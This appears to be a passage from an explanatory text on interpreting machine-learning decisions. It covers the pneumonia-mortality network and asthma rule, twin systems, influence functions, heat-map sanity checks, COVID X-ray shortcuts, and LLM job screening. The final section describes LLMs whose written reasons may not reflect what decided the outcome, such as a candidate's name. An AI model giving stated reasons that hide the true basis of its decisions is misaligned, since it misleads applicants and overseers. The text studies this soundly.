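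Turning k-NN or an SVM into a network, however, works better than the reverse. It is exact and takes almost no computation, and the designer already knows what every unit means. Turning a trained network into a kernel machine requires its training history and produces a similarity measure that nobody chose or wrote down. An applicant who learned that she was similar to E by this measure would reasonably ask in what respect. For this kind of question, *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2022) develops a version of LRP that divides a similarity score among pairs of features, one from each case. But a bank that needs this method has to explain the similarity as well as the decision, and to that extent the ranking is right about networks.

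The type of model is still a crude guide to how hard a decision is to explain. Bley and colleagues trained two Gaussian SVMs on the same chemical measurements of about 4,900 white wines to predict which wines tasters would rate highly. With γ at 0.0001, each measurement had an almost straight-line effect, so one weight per feature would describe the model fairly well. With γ at 0.2, predicted quality was highest at moderate sugar levels in wines low in chloride, a component of salt, but fell with any extra sugar in wines high in chloride. A winemaker could therefore get a simple rule about sugar only from the first SVM.

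## Predicting pneumonia deaths: a network set aside and networks explained by similar patients

In the 1990s, a group of American researchers trained a neural network to predict which people with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could identify low-risk patients and safely treat them at home. It was their most accurate model, but they decided not to use it on patients because they could not tell what it had learned. The people affected by such a model are pneumonia patients whom a hospital may send home.

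### What the 1997 paper reports

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals. They trained eight models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352, of whom 11% had died. The models included a neural network, k-NN, a method that learns if-then rules, and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Each patient had 46 features, such as age, blood pressure and whether they had asthma. Seventeen of these were entered twice, as an exact number and as a range, which made 63 inputs.

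The network had eight hidden units and about 600 weights. For k-NN the team chose k = 400, so a patient's estimated risk was the share of the 400 most similar past patients who had died. A small k would have made the estimates too coarse to be of much use. With k = 5, the two lowest possible estimates are 0% and 20%, while the average risk is 11%.

The team ranked the patients by predicted risk and counted the deaths among the lowest-risk 10%, 20% and so on. The table gives the averages over repeated random splits of the data.

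| Share of patients predicted to survive | Of these, died (network) | Of these, died (k-NN) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| 60% | 2.9% | 3.4% |

The network did slightly better than k-NN at every level. For every 1,000 patients ranked in the safest 30%, k-NN included six more who died than the network did. On the original split, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of one another. The team estimated that between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients would be needed to show that any of the other models really differed from logistic regression.

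The paper discusses intelligibility only briefly. It calls the "black-box nature" of networks a weakness, because it is difficult to inspect a trained network or add medical expertise to it. Otherwise it compares the models mainly by size, since doctors could work through a small one on paper. The smallest needed nine features and ten parameters. The largest was k-NN, with 620,362 parameters, because it needs every stored value of every past patient.

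The paper lists asthma as a feature but reports no finding about it. It explicitly assumes that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, an assumption that turned out to matter. The team could not check this because the database covered only hospitalized patients.

### The asthma rule, as Caruana told it later

The well-known part of the story comes from Rich Caruana, a member of the team who later worked at Microsoft. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule learner produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana recalls asking the project's doctors about it. They regarded asthma as a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably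 real, because people with asthma notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner, and hospitals treat them aggressively, sometimes in intensive care. The 2015 paper states more firmly that these patients usually went straight to intensive care. Neither account gives treatment figures, so the explanation, though plausible, depends on the doctors' judgement.

The rule was accurate for patients in hospital but dangerous for deciding whom to admit, because an asthmatic patient sent home because of the model's prediction would lose the care that had kept the risk low. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because the pattern held for them too. Whether the model is right depends on its use. Caruana notes that an insurer forecasting deaths under normal care would want the pattern left in.

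The team inferred that the network had learned the pattern from its presence in the rules, without observing it in the network directly. According to the 2015 paper, if the rules contained the pattern, the network "certainly" did too, but slides by Caruana (2017) use the word "probably". The logistic regression model had also learned the pattern, but the team could fix that by correcting a single weight. They also knew ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they worried that it might contain other such patterns that the rule learner had missed. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home.

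Later work suggests the worry was justified. Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model, which has a separate curve for each feature plus a few for pairs of features, on the same 9,847 patients. Its curves showed a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana's 2017 account adds heart disease. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, giving a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived 85.7% of the time, against 84.3%. The later researchers therefore lost little or no accuracy by choosing a readable model.

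Deleting the asthma feature would not have safely fixed the problem, because other features, such as wheezing, carry some of the same information. Caruana told Communications of the ACM that designers should keep such variables in the model to see how it uses them.

The team could have tested the network for the asthma pattern much as a bank can test the effect of Jane's age. They could have switched each test patient's asthma value between "yes" and "no", adjusted the count of other diseases to match, and checked whether the predicted risk rose or fell. Doing this for every yes/no feature would probably have revealed the chest pain pattern too, but not patterns that depend on a combination of features. The network was therefore easier to understand than the decision to drop it suggests, provided that a doctor reviewed the results.

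The team's later paper also differs in emphasis from the story. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, including Caruana, studied 2,287 other patients, some of whom had stayed at home. They counted certain admissions to intensive care as a bad outcome, which should make it harder for good treatment to hide a high risk. A neural network predicted best, and they concluded that it was important to seek the most accurate model possible.

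### Would k-NN have shown the pattern?

k-NN would probably have absorbed the asthma pattern as well. If asthmatic patients survived more often, a new patient with asthma would have had more of them among the 400 neighbours, and so a lower estimated risk. The effect may have been weak, because the distance gave asthma no more importance than any of the other 62 inputs.

A doctor who asked for the explanation would have received 400 records, or a summary such as "394 of the 400 most similar patients survived". For an asthmatic patient, this would be faithful to the model but dangerously reassuring. None of the 46 features recorded how the hospital had treated patients, so the records would not have shown that some of the survivors had been in intensive care. The database also used zero both for a normal result and for one that the medical record did not mention, and 91% of patients had a heart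 rate recorded as zero. Two patients could therefore appear similar because the same results were missing from both their medical records.

The rule was alarming because it covered all asthmatic patients and any doctor could compare it with what they knew. A list of neighbours shows only which patients are similar to one patient, not how the model treats asthma in general. To find that out with k-NN, the team would have had to switch the asthma feature on and off and compare the predictions, as with the network. The effect of asthma mattered most for these patients, and k-NN, though supposedly transparent, was no better than the network at revealing it. Both were worse than rules or a weighted sum.

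### A network as the distance metric

Doctors are nevertheless used to reasoning from cases. In 1999 Caruana and four colleagues proposed a way to give them cases for a model that does not use any. Their paper, *Case-Based Explanation of Non-Case-Based Learning Methods*, suggests using the trained network as the distance metric. For a new patient x, the computer records the outputs of the hidden units, does the same for every past patient s, and looks for the closest match:

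dₕ(s, x) = √( Σⱼ (hⱼ(s) − hⱼ(x))² )

Here hⱼ is the output of hidden unit j. In the pneumonia network, these outputs would have represented each patient with eight numbers instead of 63 inputs. Features that have no effect in the network drop out of the comparison, and features that have a large effect count for more.

In the loan network from the worked example, the hidden outputs are (0, 1) for both X and F, who had no income, because any difference in income below 10,000 has no effect on them. F was no closer to X than D was by ordinary distance, but by the network's distance F is 0 away from X, D is 1 away and C is 1.41 away. X might well object to being compared with F, and that would be a fair criticism of the network.

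### Twin systems and what people made of them

Mark Keane and Eoin Kenny of University College Dublin revived the idea under the name "twin systems". A twin system pairs a neural network with a k-NN search over the same training data. The network makes the decision, and the search uses weights extracted from the network to find cases that explain it. In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (2019), Keane and Kenny surveyed 1,102 papers to trace earlier work of this kind and found fewer than five that had adequately tested whether the cases helped anyone.

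The choice of weights can change which cases people see. If the loan network's twin multiplies each hidden unit's output by its weight in the final score (2 for income and −1 for debt), E moves ahead of B in the ranking of neighbours. A letter with four neighbours would then list three defaulters and one person who repaid, instead of two of each.

Kenny, Quinn and Keane used handwritten digits in the first user test of their twins. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) then reported two further experiments involving 349 people. Participants saw a digit, the network's label for it, and either the three nearest training images or three unrelated ones. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the label was correct. Because the network was right about 99% of the time, the researchers collected genuine errors from several runs. They varied how many of these errors each participant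 saw.

The neighbours made no significant difference to ratings of correct labels, but they made wrong labels seem slightly less wrong, raising the average rating from 1.62 to 1.82 in the first experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the second. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019) shows how this can happen with a network that mislabels a 6 as a 0. The image's nearest neighbours also look like a 6 but are labelled 0, so the viewer can see that the error follows from the training data.

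Trust in the system depended on the errors people saw and not on the explanations. It was highest in the groups where 3% or 4% of the labels were wrong and lower in the groups with more errors, and showing neighbours did not restore it. Oddly, the groups with more errors also rated each error as less wrong. This may partly reflect which images people happened to see, since those in the groups with the fewest errors saw only about one each.

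A designer could use such neighbours to find bad labels. Showing them to patients is riskier, because participants who could read the digits perfectly well still became a little more lenient towards mistakes, and a patient usually can't see that a diagnosis is wrong. Later experiments therefore used Kannada, an Indian script whose digits most participants could not read. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) points out that nobody had previously tested these explanations on unfamiliar images. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) used 36 Kannada digits, half of them misclassified, and compared the ordinary nearest neighbours with neighbours chosen to be more typical of their class. People spotted more errors when shown the more typical neighbours. In the earlier Dublin experiments with borderline drinkers, too, the most helpful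 cases were not the nearest ones.

Dodge would show similar cases only if the model is k-NN or something close to it, because otherwise they suggest a way of deciding that the model did not use. Measuring similarity by the outputs of the last hidden layer weakens this objection, because the network's score depends on an applicant only through those outputs. X and F are therefore bound to get the same decision. But the network does not decide by a vote among neighbours, and other neighbours can point to a different decision. Ye, Leake and colleagues, in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, remove the mismatch with a network that learns how to compare cases and then decides from the nearest ones, so the cases shown are the ones it used.

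### Similar cases and influential cases

A patient who sees the neighbours of an ordinary network may assume that the prediction came from them. Which past cases shaped the network's weights is a separate question. A past case's influence is usually defined as how much the output would change if that case were removed and the network trained again.

The loan network is small enough to try this on. Suppose the bank keeps the two hidden units fixed and fits only the two output weights, by least squares, to labels of +1 for repaid and −1 for defaulted. The weights are then ½ and −½, and X's score is −0.5. The fourth column of the table shows how this score changes when the bank leaves out one customer and refits the weights.

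| Left out | Hidden outputs | Distance from X | Actual change in X's score | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, defaulted | (0, 1) | 0.00 | +0.041 | +0.038 |
| D, defaulted | (0, 2) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| C, repaid | (1, 0) | 1.41 | +0.014 | +0.013 |
| B, repaid | (2, 1) | 2.00 | −0.017 | −0.013 |
| E, defaulted | (1, 3) | 2.24 | 0 | 0 |
| A, repaid | (3, 0) | 3.16 | −0.115 | −0.038 |

A is the customer least like X but has by far the largest influence. D is the second most similar but has no influence, because the fitted network already gives it a score of exactly −1 and it therefore exerts no pull on the weights. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, describe the general difference: similarity compares two cases, whereas influence also depends on the training error on the past case and the particular output being explained.

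Retraining once for every past patient is too slow for a large network. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the standard shortcut, the influence function, which works out the effect of a very small change in the importance of one training case. Scaled up to a full removal, it gives

change in f(x) ≈ a(x) · H⁻¹ g(s)

Here g(s) is the slope of the error on past case s as the weights change, which is that case's pull on the weights. The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the total error curves, and its inverse is used to calculate how the weights move when that pull is removed. The term a(x) converts this movement into a change in the new case's score. The formula produces the last column of the table, which is nearly right for F and C but shows only a third of A's true effect, because removing a customer so unlike the others is too large a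 change for the formula to estimate well.

### How reliable the estimates are

The formula is even harder to apply to deep networks. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) points out that their Hessians have no inverse, and that a large model's Hessian is too big to compute directly. Practical methods use approximations, and until recently few people had checked whether the cases these methods select are the relevant ones.

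Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran such a check on small language models. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a pronoun like "himself" that refers back to the subject, and retrained the model. If the model then failed on test sentences it had previously got right, it had evidently learned the property from the removed sentences, so a good influence method should rank those sentences highly.

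For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the right property. For "himself" and similar words, the figure was at most 30%, while a keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, such as which country a city belongs to, the best result was 35%. Many of the other sentences were loosely relevant. With one method, 66% of the top sentences for facts from Wikipedia mentioned just one of the two things the fact connects. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence scores can lead people to blame the wrong data.

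Better approximations would still leave open which kind of influence to measure. Li and colleagues used a simple classifier of clothing pictures, for which they could calculate influence accurately. The ranking of the training pictures still changed when they measured influence on the raw score instead of the error, or the effect of removing a picture instead of giving it more weight. The effect of a single training step was almost unrelated to the effect of re-optimising the whole model. A hospital that reports "the most influential past patients" therefore has to say which effect it measured.

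Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, note that the same data can produce different networks, depending on the randomly chosen starting weights and order of the cases. They propose predicting how a training case changes the spread of outputs over many runs, and they found cases that changed the spread drastically without necessarily changing the average. Their method is more useful to a designer deciding what data to collect than to a patient, whose prediction came from a single network.

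### What a borrowed neighbour leaves hidden

Neighbours from a network can still be informative if the hospital describes them correctly, as past patients whom the network represents in a similar way. *Opening the black box of machine learning in radiology* proposes using them to judge confidence in a result. The radiologist can be more confident if the cases around a new scan share its label, and should be more cautious if their labels are mixed. A scan with no close neighbours is unlike any past case in the library. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* uses the ten most similar participants to show how memory and thinking changed over the following years, up to six where records exist. A patient may care more about this forecast than about the network, but it does not explain why the network suspected dementia.

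Showing someone a similar patient does not explain what makes the two patients similar. A twin system calculates similarity from the network's trained weights, the part of the network that people already could not read.

If the pneumonia network had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, its hidden units would tend to place an asthmatic patient near low-risk patients, most of whom had survived. The doctor would see a list of survivors and feel more confident about sending the patient home. An attentive doctor might notice that the network had matched someone with asthma to much healthier people, but the list would not show why. To find out, the hospital would have to change the patient's features one at a time and see which changes produced different neighbours.

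## A digit reader and a chest X-ray classifier: what hidden units and heat maps show

Burrell's 2016 paper also examines the hidden units of a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. A person explaining how to recognise digits would probably mention their parts, such as the two loops of an 8 or the horizontal bar of a 7. Burrell found that none of the hidden units corresponded to a stroke or curve that a person would name, although together they allowed the network to distinguish the digits.

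### Which properties make a network opaque

Burrell's network was tiny by current standards, so its size does not seem to explain why its decisions were hard to follow. But in 2024 Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, argued that size is what makes a network's decisions hard to follow.

Søgaard separates two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how the training data produced its weights. To find the causes, he takes two models that people consider transparent, a small decision tree and a naive Bayes classifier, which combines one simple probability per feature. He then adds one property of deep networks at a time. If the model becomes opaque, that property is enough to cause opacity.

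| Property | Meaning | Inference-opaque? | Training-opaque? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many weights | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Calculates with continuous numbers | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Output is not a weighted sum of the inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Hidden units have no assigned meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Learns from small random batches, in some order | No | Yes |

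The argument about size is that nobody can follow a decision tree with a million nested conditions or a naive Bayes decision that depends on thousands of words. The training of a large naive Bayes model is still transparent, though, because each probability is a simple statistic of the training data.

Søgaard rules out continuity as the reason networks are hard to understand, because naive Bayes works with continuous probabilities and people can follow it when it is small. People can also follow small decision trees, which are nonlinear, and the usual nonlinear step in a network, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is no harder than a tax that starts above a threshold. Hidden units without a meaning combine several quantities into one, but people often do this too, as when they use mass instead of volume times density. A unit that combines hundreds of pixels is hard to understand,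 but Søgaard attributes this to size.

The order of the training cases cannot affect inference-opacity, because a random number generator could in principle produce the same weights without any training, and that network would be just as hard to interpret. But even a network with two weights is training-opaque if it learned from thousands of cases in a random order that nobody recorded.

This analysis explains why Burrell's digit reader is opaque, since even a network with only 400 input pixels and 25 hidden units has more than 10,000 weights. It also undermines the conventional ranking, because a k-NN model with many stored cases, or a Gaussian SVM with hundreds of support vectors, is inference-opaque for the same reason as a network. The methods differ most clearly in training. k-NN just stores its cases, and an SVM has the same optimum regardless of the order of its training cases.

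But Søgaard's definition is about why a model behaves as it does in general, while Jane's question is about one feature, her age. A single number answers that question in a linear model with a million weights. The Gaussian model in the loan example has no such number, even though it has only two features and four stored cases. So nonlinearity matters more for questions like Jane's than Søgaard's test suggests.

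### How to make a heat map

Søgaard compares explaining a network to summarising a long book, where a shorter summary has to leave more out. A heat map is a very short summary. It colours an image to show which parts counted towards the network's answer, with one number per pixel or region in place of millions of weights.

The simplest version uses the gradient:

Eⱼ = ∂S/∂xⱼ

S is the network's score for one answer, such as "pneumonia", and xⱼ is the brightness of pixel j. For each pixel, the map shows how quickly the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It has the same weakness as the slopes in the loan network, where income had a slope of zero for an applicant who needed more income.

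Integrated gradients reduce this problem by starting from a baseline image x̄, usually a black one:

Eⱼ = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xⱼ dα

The method fades the image in from black, averages each pixel's slope along the way, and multiplies that average by how much the pixel changed. For the loan applicant with an income of 0.9 and a debt of 2, the baseline is the approved applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 1. The average slope for income along the path is about 1.9 and income changes by −2.1, so income gets a score of −4. Debt gets a score of −1.

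Because of the multiplication, a pixel as black as the baseline always gets zero credit, however the network uses it. Air around a collapsed lung looks dark on an X-ray, so a map with a black baseline may give little credit to the area that matters most.

Grad-CAM works with larger regions. It is designed for convolutional networks, which scan an image with many small filters. The last of these layers produces a coarse grid Aₖ for each filter k, showing where in the image that filter responded. Grad-CAM then calculates

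αₖ = average of ∂S/∂Aₖ(u,v) over all grid positions (u,v)

map(u,v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u,v))

Each grid's weight reflects how strongly the score depends on it. The map is the weighted sum of the grids, with any negative totals set to zero, so it does not show evidence against the answer.

The heat map looks smoother and more detailed than it is. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used a network that turns a 320 by 320 pixel X-ray into a 10 by 10 grid. Each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels, and software stretches the grid to fit the image.

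They also point out that in this common type of network, which averages its last grids before calculating the score, the map contains the same evidence as the score. If M is the weighted sum before the negative values are removed, then

average of M over the grid ∝ score − bias

Suppose a grid has four cells with values 3, 1, −1 and 1. Their average is 1, and rearranging them would not change it. The map shows how the evidence is spread over the image, so it cannot serve as an independent check on the score.

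### Randomising the network

A heat map may look convincing simply because it outlines the object in the picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a test for this. The researchers replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output through 17 blocks of layers until nothing it had learned was left. A map that explains what the network learned should change drastically as the weights are replaced.

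Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the network's weights were randomised. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the layers, stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. With integrated gradients, the sign of each pixel's contribution soon lost any relation to the original map, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had random weights. This is probably because the method multiplies by the pixel values, which copies the outline into the map.

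In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images, it did no better than guessing. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in a picture of a 0. The researchers found such maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model.

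Later work qualified some of these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that integrated gradients are sensitive to randomisation. The correlation between old and new maps fell to near zero once the last layer was randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images used. Its test pictures contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good map had to pick out that object. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this modified test. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared.

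Passing the randomisation test also proves little. Both networks that Chapagai and colleagues trained passed it in 2026, because their Grad-CAM maps had almost no correlation with the maps made after randomising the last layer. This rules out the possibility that Grad-CAM was only detecting edges, but it does not show that the maps are accurate.

### Comparing maps with radiologists

In the other well-known test, from 2022, Adriel Saporta of New York University and colleagues checked whether heat maps point to the disease. They tested seven widely used methods on chest X-rays. Radiologists had outlined each finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and other radiologists marked the same X-rays independently to show how well a human expert would do. The maps did worse than these other radiologists, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with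 human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*.

Chapagai and colleagues tested two networks of their own on the same benchmark. The point that radiologists marked as most representative fell inside the outline for 88.8% of 520 findings. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside it for 57.5% with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the image into patches and compares them with one another. Success varied greatly with the disease. The convolutional network's maps found 96% of enlarged hearts on X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, but 5% of cases of thickened lung lining on X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi.

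A heat map that misses the area a radiologist outlined may still be accurate about the network. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a set of brain scans in which the type of tumour can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour. If a network has learned to do this, an accurate map will highlight those parts and score badly against a radiologist's outline of the tumour. A map that always highlights the tumour would score well, even though it would be wrong about what the network used.

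Occlusion, which here means covering one part of the image at a time, tests faithfulness more directly. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) did this for 984 findings, using a grid of 16 by 16 squares. With all three network designs, one way of drawing the maps agreed more with the radiologists' boxes when the standard for overlap was loose, but less with the effects of covering squares. A hospital that chose its maps by how sensible they looked to radiologists could therefore end up with the less faithful ones.

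Covering part of an X-ray with a grey square may change the score simply because the network's training X-rays had no grey squares in them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) recommends replacements that keep the image realistic, and hiding the patch from the calculation when the network is a vision transformer, which it says is still uncommon in medical imaging.

### What the tests of 2026 add

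Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a hospital can use a heat map to tell that a particular answer is wrong, whereas earlier studies mostly examined whether maps look right. They trained their networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, so a warning would have been valuable.

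For each flag, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest rather than the surrounding image. The table shows the results for the convolutional network. The last two columns give the probability that a correct flag scores higher than a false one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Confidence is the distance between the network's score and its threshold.

| Test site | Hottest point inside the marked finding | Telling correct flags from false: map | Telling correct flags from false: confidence |
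|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 49% | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 54% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 33% | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The network's confidence helped modestly at every site in telling correct flags from false alarms, but the heat map helped only in Hanoi. Even there, adding the map to an error detector tuned at the training hospital made the detector perform worse. Flags with concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be false alarms at the training hospital, but more likely to be correct in Hanoi. Much of this reversal probably arose because the network flagged a different mix of diseases at each site.

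The study tested only one way of turning a map into a number, and no radiologist looked at the maps, so a person might notice something that the number misses. Still, the maps for false alarms were usually centred on the chest as firmly as those for correct findings, so a reader who checks only that the network "looked at the lungs" will learn little.

The problem persists in newer models. Vision-language models answer written questions about an image, and developers often explain the answers with maps of attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each patch of the image. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) compared these maps with the effect of covering each patch. In three versions of MedGemma, a medical model, patches with more attention tended to matter slightly less, with correlations between −0.05 and −0.17. On another set of X-rays the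 correlation was about +0.06, also too weak to be of much use.

Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when it received only the text of the question. A heat map of the image explains almost nothing about such a model's answers, because the image hardly affected them.

Two conventional X-ray classifiers did better in the same study. Their Grad-CAM maps matched the radiologists' outlines more closely than chance on every measure, though not by a large margin. For one classifier, only 21% of the map's total weight fell inside the outlines, about the same as for the best vision-language model. The 2022 conclusion about heat maps therefore still holds, and patients and doctors have even less reason to trust attention maps.

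### A faithful map can still leave out the reason

Some of these maps misrepresent the network, such as the guided backpropagation maps that changed little after randomisation and attention maps that highlight patches with no effect on the answer. Researchers can check for this by changing the highlighted region and running the network again, and a better method may fix the problem.

A heat map can also be faithful without giving patients the explanation they want. Suppose a network flags pneumonia, the map highlights the lower left lung, and the network no longer flags pneumonia when that region is covered. The patient then knows where the evidence was, but not whether it was a cloudy patch typical of infection, the shadow of a rib or a wire from a heart monitor, because the map would look the same in each case. Like other attributions, the map does not show what would change the answer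 or why the region's appearance suggests pneumonia.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a teaching experiment in which a network learned to label any picture with a white square in one corner as a car. On pictures with the square, the hottest point fell on that corner in 100% of Grad-CAM maps and 96% of gradient maps. On pictures without it, the figures were 92% and 56%. The textbook counts this in Grad-CAM's favour, because the network still relied on the corner when it was empty. But someone who saw only the map for a picture without the square would find an ordinary corner highlighted and could not guess that a white square there would make the network label the picture a car.

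The written name of a finding may therefore be more useful to a patient than the map. A radiologist can say what is in the highlighted region, but this is the radiologist's reading of the X-ray, and the network may have responded to something else.

### How maps help experts find shortcuts

The best argument for heat maps is that they help designers discover when a network relies on something irrelevant. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks. Their X-rays of people without COVID-19 came from one American hospital, while the 408 images of people with it came mostly from scientific publications and websites. A network could therefore use any difference between the two collections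 to predict whether someone had COVID-19.

The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters marking the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows and the edges of the image. The style of the letters differed between the collections, which may help explain the loss.

To test the suspicion, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between an image with COVID-19 and one without, and the predicted odds of disease moved with the letters. The change was significantly larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size. They also trained a second type of network to alter an X-ray until it resembled those in the other collection. This network made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed letters. The altered images are a form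 of counterfactual explanation, and they show what has to change as well as where.

The researchers concluded that hospitals should require explanations of this kind before using such a network. Testing at a new hospital is not enough, because some shortcuts work there too. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, and if more men than women test positive at both hospitals, it can use sex to predict the disease at both.

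People could identify the letters as a problem from the heat maps partly because a letter is easy to see and clearly not a symptom. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reported heat maps that highlighted both diseased areas and tubes, wires and annotations, but concluded only that this possibly reflected a shortcut. Very ill patients often have tubes, so an experiment like swapping the letters is needed to settle the question.

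Other shortcuts rely on features that people cannot see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes networks that exploit signs of sex and race when detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. A doctor would have seen nothing suspicious in a single heat map, but the study found the shortcuts by measuring how closely the maps for disease matched those of networks trained to predict sex or race.

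People may also miss visible shortcuts unless they know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend networks that identify dog breeds. Some of the networks relied on a planted shortcut. Participants saw heat maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. None of the explanations helped participants detect the faulty networks if they had not been told about possible shortcuts. Heat maps did not help even those who had been told. The only method that seemed to help them was one that measures how strongly a concept chosen in advance, such as stripes, affects the answer.

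*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may contain enough information to reveal an unknown shortcut. If people still miss the shortcut, software should search for it. One such method, described in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), sorts the maps of many images into groups with similar patterns. An expert can then inspect a few groups, which reduces the need to review large sets of maps by hand, a problem noted in *RoentMod* (2025).

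A patient has only one heat map. If it highlights the letter L in the corner of the X-ray, the patient has good reason to ask about it, but only someone with access to the network can erase the letter and see whether the diagnosis changes.

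## A language model that screens job applicants: internal features and stated reasons

A heat map shows a patient where a network found its evidence but gives no reason in words, whereas a large language model (LLM) can write one. An LLM is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating each token from all the text before it. Employers use LLMs to screen job applications. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) mentions LinkedIn and Indeed, which process hundreds of millions of candidate profiles, among the platforms that have deployed such systems.

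Suppose a model rejects an applicant and writes that her CV shows too little experience with cloud software. The model produced this explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that it names what determined the decision. The applicant will probably still take it for the cause of the rejection, because it is specific and sounds like it came from a recruiter who read her CV carefully.

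A reason that the model writes after its decision cannot have influenced that decision. Many systems therefore have the model write its reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before it decides. The decision then depends partly on the reasoning, but the model can still use the whole CV, so an applicant's name can affect the decision without appearing in the reasoning.

### One CV under different names

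Karvonen and Marks tested whether this happens, using a method that economists developed to measure discrimination by employers. They took 111 real CVs from information technology and changed the candidate's name to suggest a Black or a White person, and a man or a woman. The model had to answer yes or no to inviting the candidate for an interview. The copies were otherwise identical, so a consistent difference between them has to come from the name:

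racial gap = share of CVs accepted with Black names − share accepted with White names

Three of the models were commercial: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet, made by Anthropic, Marks's employer. The other four, Mistral Small 24B and three versions of Google's Gemma, were open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The results below are averages over the four instructions.

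The instructions worked with a simple prompt. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and the description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

| Prompt | Models | Racial gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Four open-weight models | 2 or less |
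| With Meta's company details | Mistral Small 24B | 11 |
| With Meta's company details | Three commercial models | 6 to 9 |
| The same, with written reasoning | Three commercial models | None measurable |
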